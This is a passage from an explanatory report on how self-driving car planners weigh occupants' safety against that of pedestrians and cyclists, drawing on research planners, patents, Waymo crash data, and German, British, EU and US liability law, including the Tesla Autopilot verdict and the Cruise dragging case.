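The simulated crashes gave weaker support. They broadly matched the risk estimates, but vulnerable road users suffered about the same total harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. The researchers attribute this to the small number of crashes and to errors in their risk model. Both explanations are plausible, but they leave the planner's own risk estimates as the main evidence that it protects pedestrians and cyclists.

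The three researchers didn't propose final values for the planner's weights or maximum risk. They want these to come from a social consensus among road users, and suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose differently. Researchers are probably right to leave that choice to society, but a carmaker would have to choose values before selling a car that uses the planner.

### Later planners

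Several groups have built on this work. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) improves the forecasts of where people will go. *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios* (2024) adds a "care cost" to protect pedestrians and cyclists, and gives it the same weight as each of the planner's two other considerations.

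Leon Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. The Munich planner estimates every risk from its own car's point of view, but two people in the same encounter can face different risks. A driver can't plan around a car hidden in their blind spot. A collision can also injure one person much more severely than the other.

Researchers simulated 683 scenes at junctions, merging lanes and motorways, with a planner that could minimise the car's own risk, everyone else's risk, or both. At one T-junction, the version that considered only the car's risk turned left ahead of approaching traffic, while the other two waited. Compared with that version, the one that considered both had 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for the car and 8.4% to 22.3% less for each of the other road users. The version that considered only other people's risk did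 worst overall because it put so much risk on its own car.

That last result matters for the non-subordination rule because the rule sets no minimum weight for an occupant's safety. A manufacturer could comply by almost ignoring its passengers' safety, and total harm might well increase. The result is limited because the simulated vehicles never reacted to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about its movements.

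Engineers at the University of Waterloo in Canada developed a planner that takes over once a crash is inevitable. According to the university's *System can minimize damage when self-driving vehicles crash*, its first rule is to avoid pedestrians, after which it compares speeds, angles, masses and types of vehicle. The engineers left it to carmakers and regulators to decide whether a car should put its own occupants first, but the pedestrian rule already settles part of that question, because the car will hit a wall to avoid a pedestrian even if that harms the passenger.

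### A duty to each person

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, reject adding up risks altogether. The group includes Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who has long worked on ethics in vehicle control. They start from the duty of care in American law, which requires drivers to take reasonable care not to hurt other road users. In their view, traffic law and court decisions already form a social contract for driving, which doesn't require drivers to work out which crash would be best for society, and a car that keeps to that contract has met its ethical obligations.

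Their main principle is that a car must not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. Within that limit, it may break a traffic rule if this is the only way to avoid an imminent collision. Otherwise, it obeys traffic law strictly, even where human drivers usually don't. They justify the exception by the legal defence of necessity and by cases such as *Leming v. Texas* (2016), in which the court accepted that a driver may leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist.

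To turn this into software, they draw three boundaries around the car. The outermost marks the distance at which other traffic starts to make the ride uncomfortable. Inside it is the duty-of-care boundary, the minimum distance the car must keep from others, which can depend on speed, weather and whether they are pedestrians or vehicles. The innermost boundary marks a collision. If a pedestrian suddenly steps out, the car must try to avoid them, but it must not bring anyone else inside the duty-of-care boundary to do so.

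D'Amato and colleagues illustrate this with a two-lane road divided by a double yellow line. A pedestrian steps out, too close for the self-driving car to stop. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line, goes around the pedestrian and returns to its lane. If another car is coming, the self-driving car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian.

The approach does not require estimating who would die, which is an advantage because such estimates are unreliable in the last second before a crash. It also keeps people who were safe out of the crash, much like the most workable reading of the German ban on sacrifice. But because it ignores how severe each collision would be, the car would hit the pedestrian at a potentially fatal speed rather than scrape an oncoming car whose driver would almost certainly be unhurt.

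The approach also tends to favour the people in the car, as any policy of braking in lane does, even though the planner has no explicit priority between groups. Since the car may not cause one collision to avoid another, it apparently couldn't swerve into an empty parked van to spare the pedestrian. The German ethics commission would have required that swerve, provided the occupants would be unhurt.

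In ordinary driving, the size of the duty-of-care boundary affects how much risk a cyclist bears, much as a weight would. If the boundary around the cyclist is 1.5 metres, the car can't pass closer than that and has to wait behind when a lorry is coming. At 1 metre, it may have room to pass. D'Amato and colleagues want the physics of the vehicle, traffic law and the reasonable expectations of other people to determine the distance. They also warn that too large a boundary can rule out the car's own escape routes. Many distances would fit that description, so the designers still have to choose one.

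### What companies have patented

Like Google's patents on lane position, the documents below show what companies considered, not how their cars drive. Patent applicants describe as many variations as they can to stop competitors from using them, and they don't have to build any.

The most explicit example is a patent Google applied for in 2012, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), which assigns numbers to different collisions. In its scenario, a self-driving car has stopped behind a large truck that hides a traffic light. The car could see the light better from the next lane. To decide whether to move, the car multiplies the severity of each bad event by its probability and adds up the results.

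| Bad event | Severity | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses other information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |

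The total is 8. In the example, a better view of the light is worth 30, so changing lanes scores 30 minus 8, or 22. The car changes lanes because that score is above the threshold of 10.

Hitting a pedestrian counts five times as much as a collision with an oncoming vehicle, but this doesn't establish that the software gives priority to people outside the car. The severities apply to events, not people, and they combine *h* and *w* in one number. Pedestrians are more likely to die in a collision than people in cars, so a ratio of five could reflect equal weights, extra weight for pedestrians or extra weight for occupants, depending on the injuries the inventors assumed.

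The inventors call the details illustrative, and nobody should take the numbers literally. If the car had planned to turn right at the light, changing lanes would add another 50 points to the penalty, and the car would stay where it was. That makes missing a turn as bad as a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian, and no company could run a taxi service on those terms.

Waymo, Google's successor, holds a later patent with the same title, in which Teller and Lombrozo (2022) apply the comparison to how far a car should take such an action. A car that could edge sideways within its lane for a better view would have to decide how far to move. This is very similar to choosing between the cyclist and the lorry.

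Woven by Toyota, a software company in the Toyota group, has applied for a patent on emergency manoeuvres that depend on who is in the car. *Mitigating an effect of a collision between a vehicle and an obstacle* (Kuehner, Yasuda and Pralle, 2024), application EP 4438425 A1, is mainly about driver assistance but also covers automated vehicles. It describes a car that can't stop in time and checks whether anyone is sitting beside the driver. The car uses its emergency brake if the seat is occupied, but if the seat is empty, it can brake and turn so that the empty side takes the impact.

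Turning the car so that an empty seat faces the obstacle makes sense for the people inside, and it doesn't require giving them extra weight, because an empty seat adds no one's risk to the sum. The turn can still affect people outside. In a car with the driver on the left and the right side empty, it means steering left, which on most roads where such cars are driven is towards oncoming traffic. A planner would have to include the risks to people outside before it turned.

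The claims, which define what the patent would protect, cover the empty seat and the value of the damaged property. The description also includes a headcount, which the claims don't cover. In one scenario, three people are on a crossing and four are in the car, and the car chooses its response "based on the first count and the second count". Kuehner and colleagues don't specify which group it would favour. A headcount alone would be a poor guide anyway, because the four have seat belts and airbags. In other scenarios, the car avoids an expensive sports car, spares a dog, or hits the side of a horse trailer that has no horse in it.

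### Driving learned from people

A planner that learns from recorded driving may have no identifiable weight for anyone's safety. Tesla's single network is the best-known example. Engineers train such a network by showing it recorded scenes, comparing its path with the human driver's, and adjusting a vast number of internal values to reduce the difference. Nobody enters a crash probability, an expected injury or a weight for a cyclist.

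The finished network copies any habit of self-protection in the recorded driving, so it behaves as if it gave extra weight to its occupants' safety. Its designers could truthfully say they never chose to put occupants first, but that would not make cyclists any safer.

Developers can also train a planner in simulation, with rewards for progress and penalties for crashes. They must then choose the size of each reward and penalty. A designer who sets the same penalty for every collision treats a broken headlight as being as bad as a cyclist's death. But these numbers only guide the training, and the finished network's driving may not consistently reflect them.

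The simulated test for the EU rule, in which an examiner moves a wall closer until the car stops swerving, can also put a number on a learned planner's weight. With the cyclist and the lorry, the examiner brings the lorry gradually closer and keeps the other risks in the table fixed. At the switching point:

implied occupant weight = reduction in the cyclist's risk ÷ increase in the occupant's risk

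If the car stops moving over when the occupant's risk on the lorry side reaches 6, the implied weight is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. If it stops at 3.5, the implied weight is 5 ÷ 2.5 = 2, so the network gives the occupant's safety twice as much weight.

Researchers can do something similar with records of real driving. They estimate the risks of the paths available to the car in thousands of encounters, then search for the weights on those risks that best explain the paths it took. This method, called inverse reinforcement learning, was developed to infer goals from behaviour and needs no access to the network.

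Both methods are less exact than the arithmetic suggests, even with good risk estimates. Comfort and delay can also move the switching point, so the examiner has to distinguish a car that protects its passenger's life from one that avoids steering for comfort or to save time. A network also may not have one stable weight. It might act as if the occupant counted double in the rain and equally in sunshine, because the recorded drivers did. A regulator would then need to test many kinds of scene and decide how to treat a network whose average weight complies with the law when its weights in some scenes don't.

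### Who gets hurt around robotaxis

Crash records show what the software does on real roads, and Waymo's are the most extensive. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that, in the latest update, Waymo's cars were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been. The difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists than for crashes overall. An independent study covering roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

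Waymo's safety data page breaks down crashes by type over the 220.6 million miles driven up to March 2026. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they come from rounded rates and percentages.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 6 | 81 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 9 | 56 | −84% |
| Motorcyclist crash with an injury | 6 | 38 | −84% |
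| Airbag fires in the Waymo car | about 13 | about 245 | −95% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | about 3 | about 50 | −94% |

The page doesn't give a separate count of injured passengers. Waymo records the worst injury to anyone in each crash, explaining that focusing on its own passengers could understate its effect on people outside the car. That is a fair reason to include other people, but not to omit a separate count for passengers. The closest substitute is the number of crashes in which an airbag deploys in the Waymo car, which indicates a hard impact but not whether anyone was hurt.

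Empty cars make the comparison harder. Hubbard reports that many of Waymo's miles carry no passenger, so its passenger injury rate per mile would look low even if the software did nothing to protect passengers. Counting airbag deployments avoids this problem because airbags fire in empty cars too, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. Waymo also argues there that empty cars are unlikely to explain the whole fall in injuries, because an empty car can still hurt people outside it. The pedestrian and cyclist figures support this argument.

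On these figures, the cars are far safer than human drivers for people on foot and on bicycles, and almost certainly for their own passengers too. Nearly all of the improvement comes from avoiding crashes, which protects everybody, so the similar reductions for the two groups (between 84% and 95%) don't show that Waymo treats them about equally. How the software weighs one person's safety against another's matters only when the car has to trade one for the other.

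Such choices would have little effect on the totals, as the earlier example illustrates. Suppose a Waymo car meets a cyclist and an oncoming lorry together once every 200 miles, or about 1.1 million times in 220 million miles. The expected number of cyclist deaths from these encounters would be 0.11 if the fleet always moved towards the lorry and 0.66 if it always passed close to the cyclist. Cyclists would face six times the risk under the second policy, but the difference is about half an expected death over the fleet's entire history.

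Chance alone could hide a much larger difference. A fleet that has had nine injury crashes with cyclists might have a long-run average of about four to seventeen over the same distance. Any priority given to occupants or bystanders would matter most in crashes that cause serious injuries, but there are only about three of those to study. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for such comparisons, points out that extrapolating from milder crashes is risky because minor and severe crashes can have different causes.

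It is also hard to see the software's choices in the figures because of how they are compiled. Waymo (2026) counts crashes regardless of fault, which is the right way to measure overall safety, but many of those crashes may have involved no choice by the software. The largest group is rear-end collisions. There were 73 with injuries, against 139 expected for human drivers, a much smaller improvement than for pedestrians. The smaller improvement might be a side effect of braking hard for people in the road, which would shift some risk from pedestrians to the people in both vehicles. It might equally be because Waymo's software can't control the driver behind.

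The comparison also leaves out motorways, and analysts have noted that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Swerving is much more dangerous for passengers at motorway speeds, so a weight that seldom matters in the city could determine who survives a motorway crash.

As in a crash investigation under the EU rules, the missing evidence is a record of the paths the software rejected and the risks it assigned to them. A company whose planner computes these risks could save them whenever the car brakes hard or swerves. A learned planner may never compute them, so an investigator would have to rebuild the scene in a simulation and run the software again.

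## Who pays when someone is hurt

In some countries, a cyclist injured by a robotaxi can be compensated without finding out how its software weighed the available paths. German law makes an insurer pay almost whatever the reason for the crash, and Britain has a similar law ready for its first self-driving vehicles. In the United States, the cyclist usually has to prove that a company was careless or its product defective. These rules also determine how much each injury costs the company that wrote the software. People who would let the courts settle whom the car should put first can argue that this cost alone will lead companies to a sensible balance between occupants and bystanders.

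| Regime | Robotaxi passenger | Owner at the wheel of a level 3 car | Pedestrian or cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| German keeper liability | Claims from the keeper's insurer, without proving fault | Probably has no claim | Claims from the keeper's insurer, without proving fault |
| Britain's 2018 Act | Claims from the vehicle's insurer | Claims from the vehicle's insurer | Claims from the vehicle's insurer |
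| EU product liability | Must show a defect | Must show a defect | Must show a defect |
| US law | Must show negligence or a defect, perhaps to an arbitrator | Must show a defect | Must show negligence or a defect |

### Germany: the keeper pays

In German law, a vehicle's keeper is the person or company that runs it for their own benefit. Under section 7 of the *Road Traffic Act* (official English translation, juris), the keeper must compensate anyone the vehicle kills or injures in operation, even if nobody was at fault. The general exception is force majeure, such as an unforeseeable avalanche. Magnus (2019), in *Autonomously driving cars and the law in Germany*, explains that a malfunction of the driving system never qualifies, because it comes from inside the vehicle.

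A child running out from behind a van isn't force majeure either, so the keeper pays even if the car reacted perfectly. An adult who did the same would probably receive less, because section 9 reduces compensation for the victim's own fault, but German law doesn't hold children under ten responsible for carelessness around moving cars. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service, victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, which spares them a long dispute about the technology.

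A robotaxi passenger has the same claim, and section 8a stops a commercial operator from excluding or limiting it by contract. But section 8 denies the claim to anyone who was "active in the operation" of the vehicle, and the Act treats a person who switches on a level 3 system as the driver. An owner who has switched on the system and is answering email when the car hits a bridge pillar therefore probably gets nothing under section 7, while a pedestrian hurt in the same crash gets full compensation. The owner would need separate accident insurance or a claim against the manufacturer.

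When an automated driving function causes the harm, the keeper's liability is capped at €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property, twice the limits for other cars. Magnus reports that legislators set the higher limits because they had little experience of such crashes, and because an automated car that goes out of control might hurt many more people before it stops. If the claims exceed the limit, each claimant receives proportionally less.

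The limit is also higher for large groups of paying passengers, rising by €600,000 for each one killed or injured beyond the eighth. If a driverless bus crashes and injures 20 paying passengers, the limit is €17.2 million, or €860,000 each. If the same bus hits 20 people at a stop, the limit stays at €10 million, or €500,000 each. Victims who can prove fault may claim more under the Civil Code, which has no such limits.

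People in other vehicles are bystanders too, but a driver who is also the vehicle's keeper has a weaker claim than a passenger. Suppose a robotaxi swerves around a child and hits an oncoming car. A passenger in that car can claim in full. The car's keeper has to share the loss under section 17, according to how far each vehicle caused the crash, and gets nothing if the accident was an "unavoidable event" for the robotaxi. An event is unavoidable if even an ideal driver couldn't have prevented it and no defect or malfunction contributed to it. *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, a German dissertation from 2025, includes dilemmas like this one as possible unavoidable events. The fit is awkward, because the robotaxi could have avoided the oncoming car, though only by hitting the child.

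If two similar cars collide and neither keeper is to blame, the keepers normally share the loss equally. Magnus describes a proposal to make the keeper of an automated car pay 60% because people expect such a car to drive more safely. He reasonably rejects it, because a keeper shouldn't have to pay more just because the car's technology reduces accidents.

### Britain: the insurer pays first

Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, when a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate everyone who is hurt, including the policyholder. In *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018), the law firm Clyde & Co calls this the "single insurer" approach and notes that even the vehicle's "driver" can claim. The owner who was answering email would therefore be much better off in Britain than in Germany.

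The insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer, according to HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018). If the vehicle was uninsured, its owner pays instead. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the fault lay in a sensor, a map or the planner.

Occupants and bystanders both lose part of their compensation if their own negligence contributed to the accident. The person in charge gets nothing if the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it shouldn't have. An insurer may also refuse to pay a policyholder who altered the software without permission or knowingly skipped a safety-critical update. According to Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer is still liable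 to other parties. It is fair to treat policyholders and bystanders differently here, because a cyclist can't check whether a passing car has the latest software.

The Act limits compensation for property damage but not for injuries. It excludes some property entirely, including the automated vehicle itself and goods the vehicle carries for payment (vLex, *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, 2018).

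The phrase "caused by an automated vehicle" may be hard to apply. If a child runs out and the car brakes perfectly but still hits the child, a court might find that the car caused the accident, at least in part, or that the child did. British courts have not yet settled the question. German law avoids it because liability depends only on whether the harm occurred in the vehicle's operation.

### The EU's new claim against manufacturers

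Manufacturers have usually played little part in claims after German crashes. Magnus explains that victims claim against the vehicle's keeper, who has almost no defences, and the keeper's insurer may then pursue the manufacturer. Insurers often fail in this, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages attribute to the complexity of the systems, limited access to their data and the burden of proving a specific breach of duty.

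The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) should make such claims easier. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and it defines software as a product. Older cars remain under the previous directive, from 1985. The new directive can also cover a robotaxi that its developer never sells, because "manufacturer" includes a company that makes a product for its own use. Member states must write the directive into national law, and in May 2026 Germany still had only a ministry draft.

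Any natural person can claim, so a cyclist has the same right as a passenger. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

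A robotaxi company in the EU could therefore owe damages for breaking the non-subordination rule. If an injured cyclist could show that the planner gave its passenger double weight in the emergency, the court would have to presume that the car was defective. The company could try to rebut this, for instance by showing that a lawful planner would have made the same manoeuvre.

The passenger's claim is less clear. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the cyclist and the wall, the car swerves into the distant wall because its planner gives both people equal weight. The passenger sues, arguing that a car which valued its passenger more would have stayed in lane. The manufacturer has a defence if compliance with the law caused the defect, and here the law forbade giving the passenger extra weight. The defence looks much weaker if the wall was close and the car swerved only because its maker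 had chosen to count cyclists double, which the law allows but doesn't require. A cautious manufacturer might therefore choose equal weights.

Proving a defect will still be difficult, but the directive helps claimants in two ways. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The second presumption matters for learned planners because they produce no record of rejected paths for a company to disclose.

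The manufacturer can avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. It can't avoid liability by blaming a third party who also contributed to the harm, such as a lorry driver who drifted over the centre line. The victim's own fault, however, may reduce the payment. Neither a contract nor a national law may limit the manufacturer's liability towards the injured person.

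### Elmore and the American bystander

Most American claims after a car crash are for negligence, so the injured person has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. When there is no human driver, that is usually the company. The injured person can also claim under product liability, where a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful.

It wasn't always clear that people outside a car could bring the second kind of claim. In April 1962, Sandra Elmore was driving a six-week-old Rambler station wagon near Northridge, California, when sparks flew from underneath it. The car swerved across the road and hit Anna May Waters's vehicle. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had come loose. The trial court dismissed both women's cases before the jury could consider them.

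In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the Supreme Court of California reversed a lower court's decision and held that a bystander can sue both the manufacturer and the retailer without proving negligence. The court wrote that bystanders deserve, "if anything," "greater protection than the consumer or user" where their injury is reasonably foreseeable, because a buyer can inspect the car and choose a reputable maker, but someone in the oncoming lane cannot. Courts in other states adopted this reasoning, including an Arizona court in *Caruth v. Mariani*, and a Missouri court quoted the passage in *Giberson v. Ford Motor Co*.

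Fixing the loose drive shaft would have protected both Elmore and Waters. The court was deciding who could sue, and it didn't consider a design that made one of them safer by putting the other at more risk. The reason it gave is still relevant to such a design, because a cyclist doesn't choose which robotaxi overtakes them, while a passenger who can't inspect the software either can at least pick another company or take the bus.

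California's later test for design defects, set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), is more relevant. The same court held that a design can be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and it put the burden of justifying the design on the manufacturer. Planning software that counted harm to its passenger twice as heavily as harm to others would be hard to justify whenever equal weights would have led to less harm overall. To make that argument, the cyclist's lawyers would first have to find out what weights the software used.

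### What a robotaxi company owes its passengers

Another line of American law favours the people inside. Courts traditionally expect a common carrier, a business that offers to transport anyone who pays, to take more than ordinary care of its passengers. California's Civil Code requires "the utmost care and diligence", and the state's Supreme Court applied this standard to a Disneyland ride in *Gomez v. Superior Court* (2005), so it seems clearly to cover robotaxis. Uber has argued that it only connects passengers with independent drivers, but a company that runs its own driverless cars can't easily make that argument.

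Not every state holds carriers to the higher duty. Arizona's Supreme Court abandoned it in *Nunez v. Professional Transit Management* (2012) and held that carriers owe reasonable care under the circumstances, like everyone else. A robotaxi company may therefore owe its passengers a higher duty of care in San Francisco than in Phoenix, even if its cars run the same software.

A passenger hurt when a car swerved away from a cyclist could argue that "utmost care" meant staying in the lane. The company would answer that it still owed the cyclist reasonable care, and that a carrier's duty to passengers doesn't permit it to run over other people. Courts have long heard similar cases in which a bus passenger falls when the driver brakes for somebody in the road. They tend to excuse a driver's reasonable reaction to a sudden danger, but a company can't easily use that excuse for a choice it programmed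 in advance.

However, a contract can leave riders with fewer legal options than bystanders. American ride-hailing companies commonly require customers to accept arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the claim instead of a jury. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court sent a couple to arbitration after they were badly hurt in an Uber, because someone had accepted the company's updated terms on the wife's phone. The couple said their daughter had done so while ordering food. Robotaxi companies can use similar clauses. A cyclist who has never used the app hasn't agreed to arbitration and can take a claim to a jury.

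So in California, a cyclist's lawsuit may be more dangerous to the company than a passenger's, even though the passenger may have the stronger legal standard. In Europe the passenger's contract matters much less, because neither a German operator nor a manufacturer under the new directive can use it to limit liability for the passenger's injuries.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict for bystanders in this field involved driver assistance rather than an automated driving system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo,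 were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and attributed the rest to McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and its punitive damages as $200 million. The compensatory figures are Tesla's third of a total of about $129 million. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

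Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator and had taken his eyes off the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. The jury was in a sense judging a trade-off, since a system that rarely interrupts an inattentive driver is convenient for the driver but dangerous for people at the roadside. Nobody suggested that the software had compared the lives of McGee and the couple.

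Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026. Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The Chamber and its allies, including an insurers' association, argue that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, argues that Tesla's conduct wasn't reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

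The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment against Tesla, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory award, the limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

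The appeal won't settle the law for robotaxis, but the apportionment suggests what a robotaxi case might cost. A robotaxi has no driver to bear two-thirds of the damages, as McGee did, so the whole amount could fall on the companies behind the car unless another road user or the victim was at fault.

### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. After stopping, it misidentified what had happened and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

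The car had no passengers to protect. Pulling out of traffic after a crash is normally a sensible precaution, but here it injured a woman further because the software had failed to recognise that she was under the car. Cruise settled with her, for $8 million to $12 million according to press reports, and no court ruled on whether the car was defective.

The settlement was a small part of what the crash cost. Within weeks, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after regulators complained that the company hadn't been open about the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

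Companies often settle such cases. Less than two weeks after its test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Uber settled with the pedestrian's relatives. No court seems to have ruled, in a widely reported judgment, on whether an automated driving system wrongly put its passenger's safety ahead of that of someone outside the car. Settlements pay victims sooner, but they leave other companies without a ruling to follow.

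### Promises to accept liability

Some manufacturers have promised to pay when their systems are driving. Håkan Samuelsson, then head of Volvo, said in October 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Volvo had no car with such a mode on sale then or ten years later.

When Mercedes-Benz introduced its level 3 system, it said it would take responsibility while the system was driving, provided that the customer used it as intended. That meant staying on approved stretches of motorway and taking over when prompted. The promise now has a limited future, because Mercedes-Benz and BMW both announced in early 2026 that they were dropping their level 3 systems. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages attribute the withdrawals to high costs and weak demand.

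In July 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from its automated parking in China. Customers could claim from the company without involving their own insurers. Cars park at walking pace, so the promise costs BYD far less than a similar one for motorway driving would. Tesla, by contrast, tells drivers that they remain responsible when they use its supervised systems.

These promises mainly reassure the owner. A pedestrian in Germany can already claim from the keeper's insurer and gains little from a statement that Mercedes addressed to its customers. Bystanders benefit indirectly, because under such a promise the company that can change the software pays. The German consumer federation vzbv (2016) wanted the law to require this by adding strict liability for manufacturers to the Road Traffic Act.

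### Whether damages could set the weights

Suppose a company pays for every injury its cars cause and wants to pay as little as possible. In the earlier example of the cyclist and the lorry, passing close to the cyclist creates a risk of 1 in 10 million for the occupant and 6 in 10 million for the cyclist. Moving towards the lorry changes these risks to 4 in 10 million and 1 in 10 million. The company can multiply each risk by the damages it would owe. The table shows its expected cost for each pass, using invented damages.

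| Path | Each claim costs $3 million | Occupant's claim costs $6 million, cyclist's $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | $2.10 | $2.40 |
| Towards the lorry | $1.50 | $2.70 |

Damages now play the same role as the weights in the planner. If an occupant's claim and a cyclist's claim cost the same, the company saves 60 cents per pass by moving the car towards the lorry. It has a financial reason to favour the occupant only if an occupant's claim costs more than 1.67 times a cyclist's.

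The argument is strong under strict liability. The company would pay for each cyclist its cars injured, and would see the total in its accounts, even if no court noticed that its fleet drives slightly too close to bicycles. Liability also covers ordinary lane position, which the EU's non-subordination rule probably doesn't.

Under negligence law the same company pays only when the victim wins, so its expected costs depend on factors unrelated to whose life matters more. If both claims are worth $3 million but a cyclist succeeds only 60% as often as a passenger, the passenger's claim costs the company 1.67 times as much on average, and the advantage of moving over disappears. Cyclists may well succeed less often, because they sometimes contribute to a crash and passengers hardly ever do. Arbitration would have the opposite effect if it made passengers' claims cheaper.

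The victim's own fault has a similar effect, even in Germany. If the cyclist broke a traffic rule and loses half the compensation, the claim costs half as much, so the cheaper path is the one close to the bicycle. A car programmed to minimize damages would therefore take more risks with people who had made a mistake, which is harder to justify than paying them less after a crash.

Earnings distort the weights further. Compensation in both Germany and the United States includes lost earning capacity, so an injured surgeon costs more than an injured pensioner. Even if the company identifies no one, the cheapest fleet policy gives cyclists less room when the company's passengers earn much more on average than the cyclists around them. The German ban on weighing personal characteristics might not cover a policy based on averages, but most people would find such a policy offensive for the same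 reason.

A death can also cost less to compensate than an injury. When a German victim dies without dependants, the main costs are medical treatment, the funeral and a payment for the grief of close relatives, for which courts have used about €10,000 as a guide. Lifelong care for a paralysed survivor can cost millions. A planner that weighted collisions by these sums would sometimes choose the deadlier one, a result that no defender of the argument can want.

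Insurance weakens the financial incentive for the people who write the software. The keeper of a private car pays a premium that hardly depends on how much room the car leaves a cyclist, and the insurer often fails to recover its money from the manufacturer. A robotaxi company that develops its own software and covers its own losses is much closer to the company in the example. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages expect more of the cost to shift from keepers and insurers to manufacturers, which would strengthen the incentive for private cars too.

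Reputation may matter more to a robotaxi company than damages. Cruise's reported settlement was about a thousandth of what General Motors had spent on the business, so the fear of losing a permit should influence a company far more than the cost of one claim. It is hard to say whether that fear does more to protect passengers or bystanders. Cruise's service ended after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but a car that drove its own passenger into a wall might frighten away customers just as quickly. Crashes that make the news also affect a company's reputation much more than minor injuries to cyclists that add up slowly.

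A company that openly used damages as weights could also face punitive damages. In the 1970s, lawyers suing Ford over fires in its Pinto showed that the company had compared the cost of safety improvements with the cost of burn injuries and deaths. The jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. A planner with a price for each victim would give a cyclist's lawyer similar evidence, and in Europe the new directive would let the lawyer ask a court to make the company disclose it.

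## Who decided, and by what procedure

In the summer of 2022, officials in Berlin and Brussels wrote into technical annexes a sentence that forbids a self-driving car to put its occupants' lives first. Neither the Bundestag nor the European Parliament voted on that sentence. The Bundestag had passed a more general law a year earlier, and most of that law's principles came from a commission that a transport minister had appointed.

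### Fourteen members and no cyclists' group

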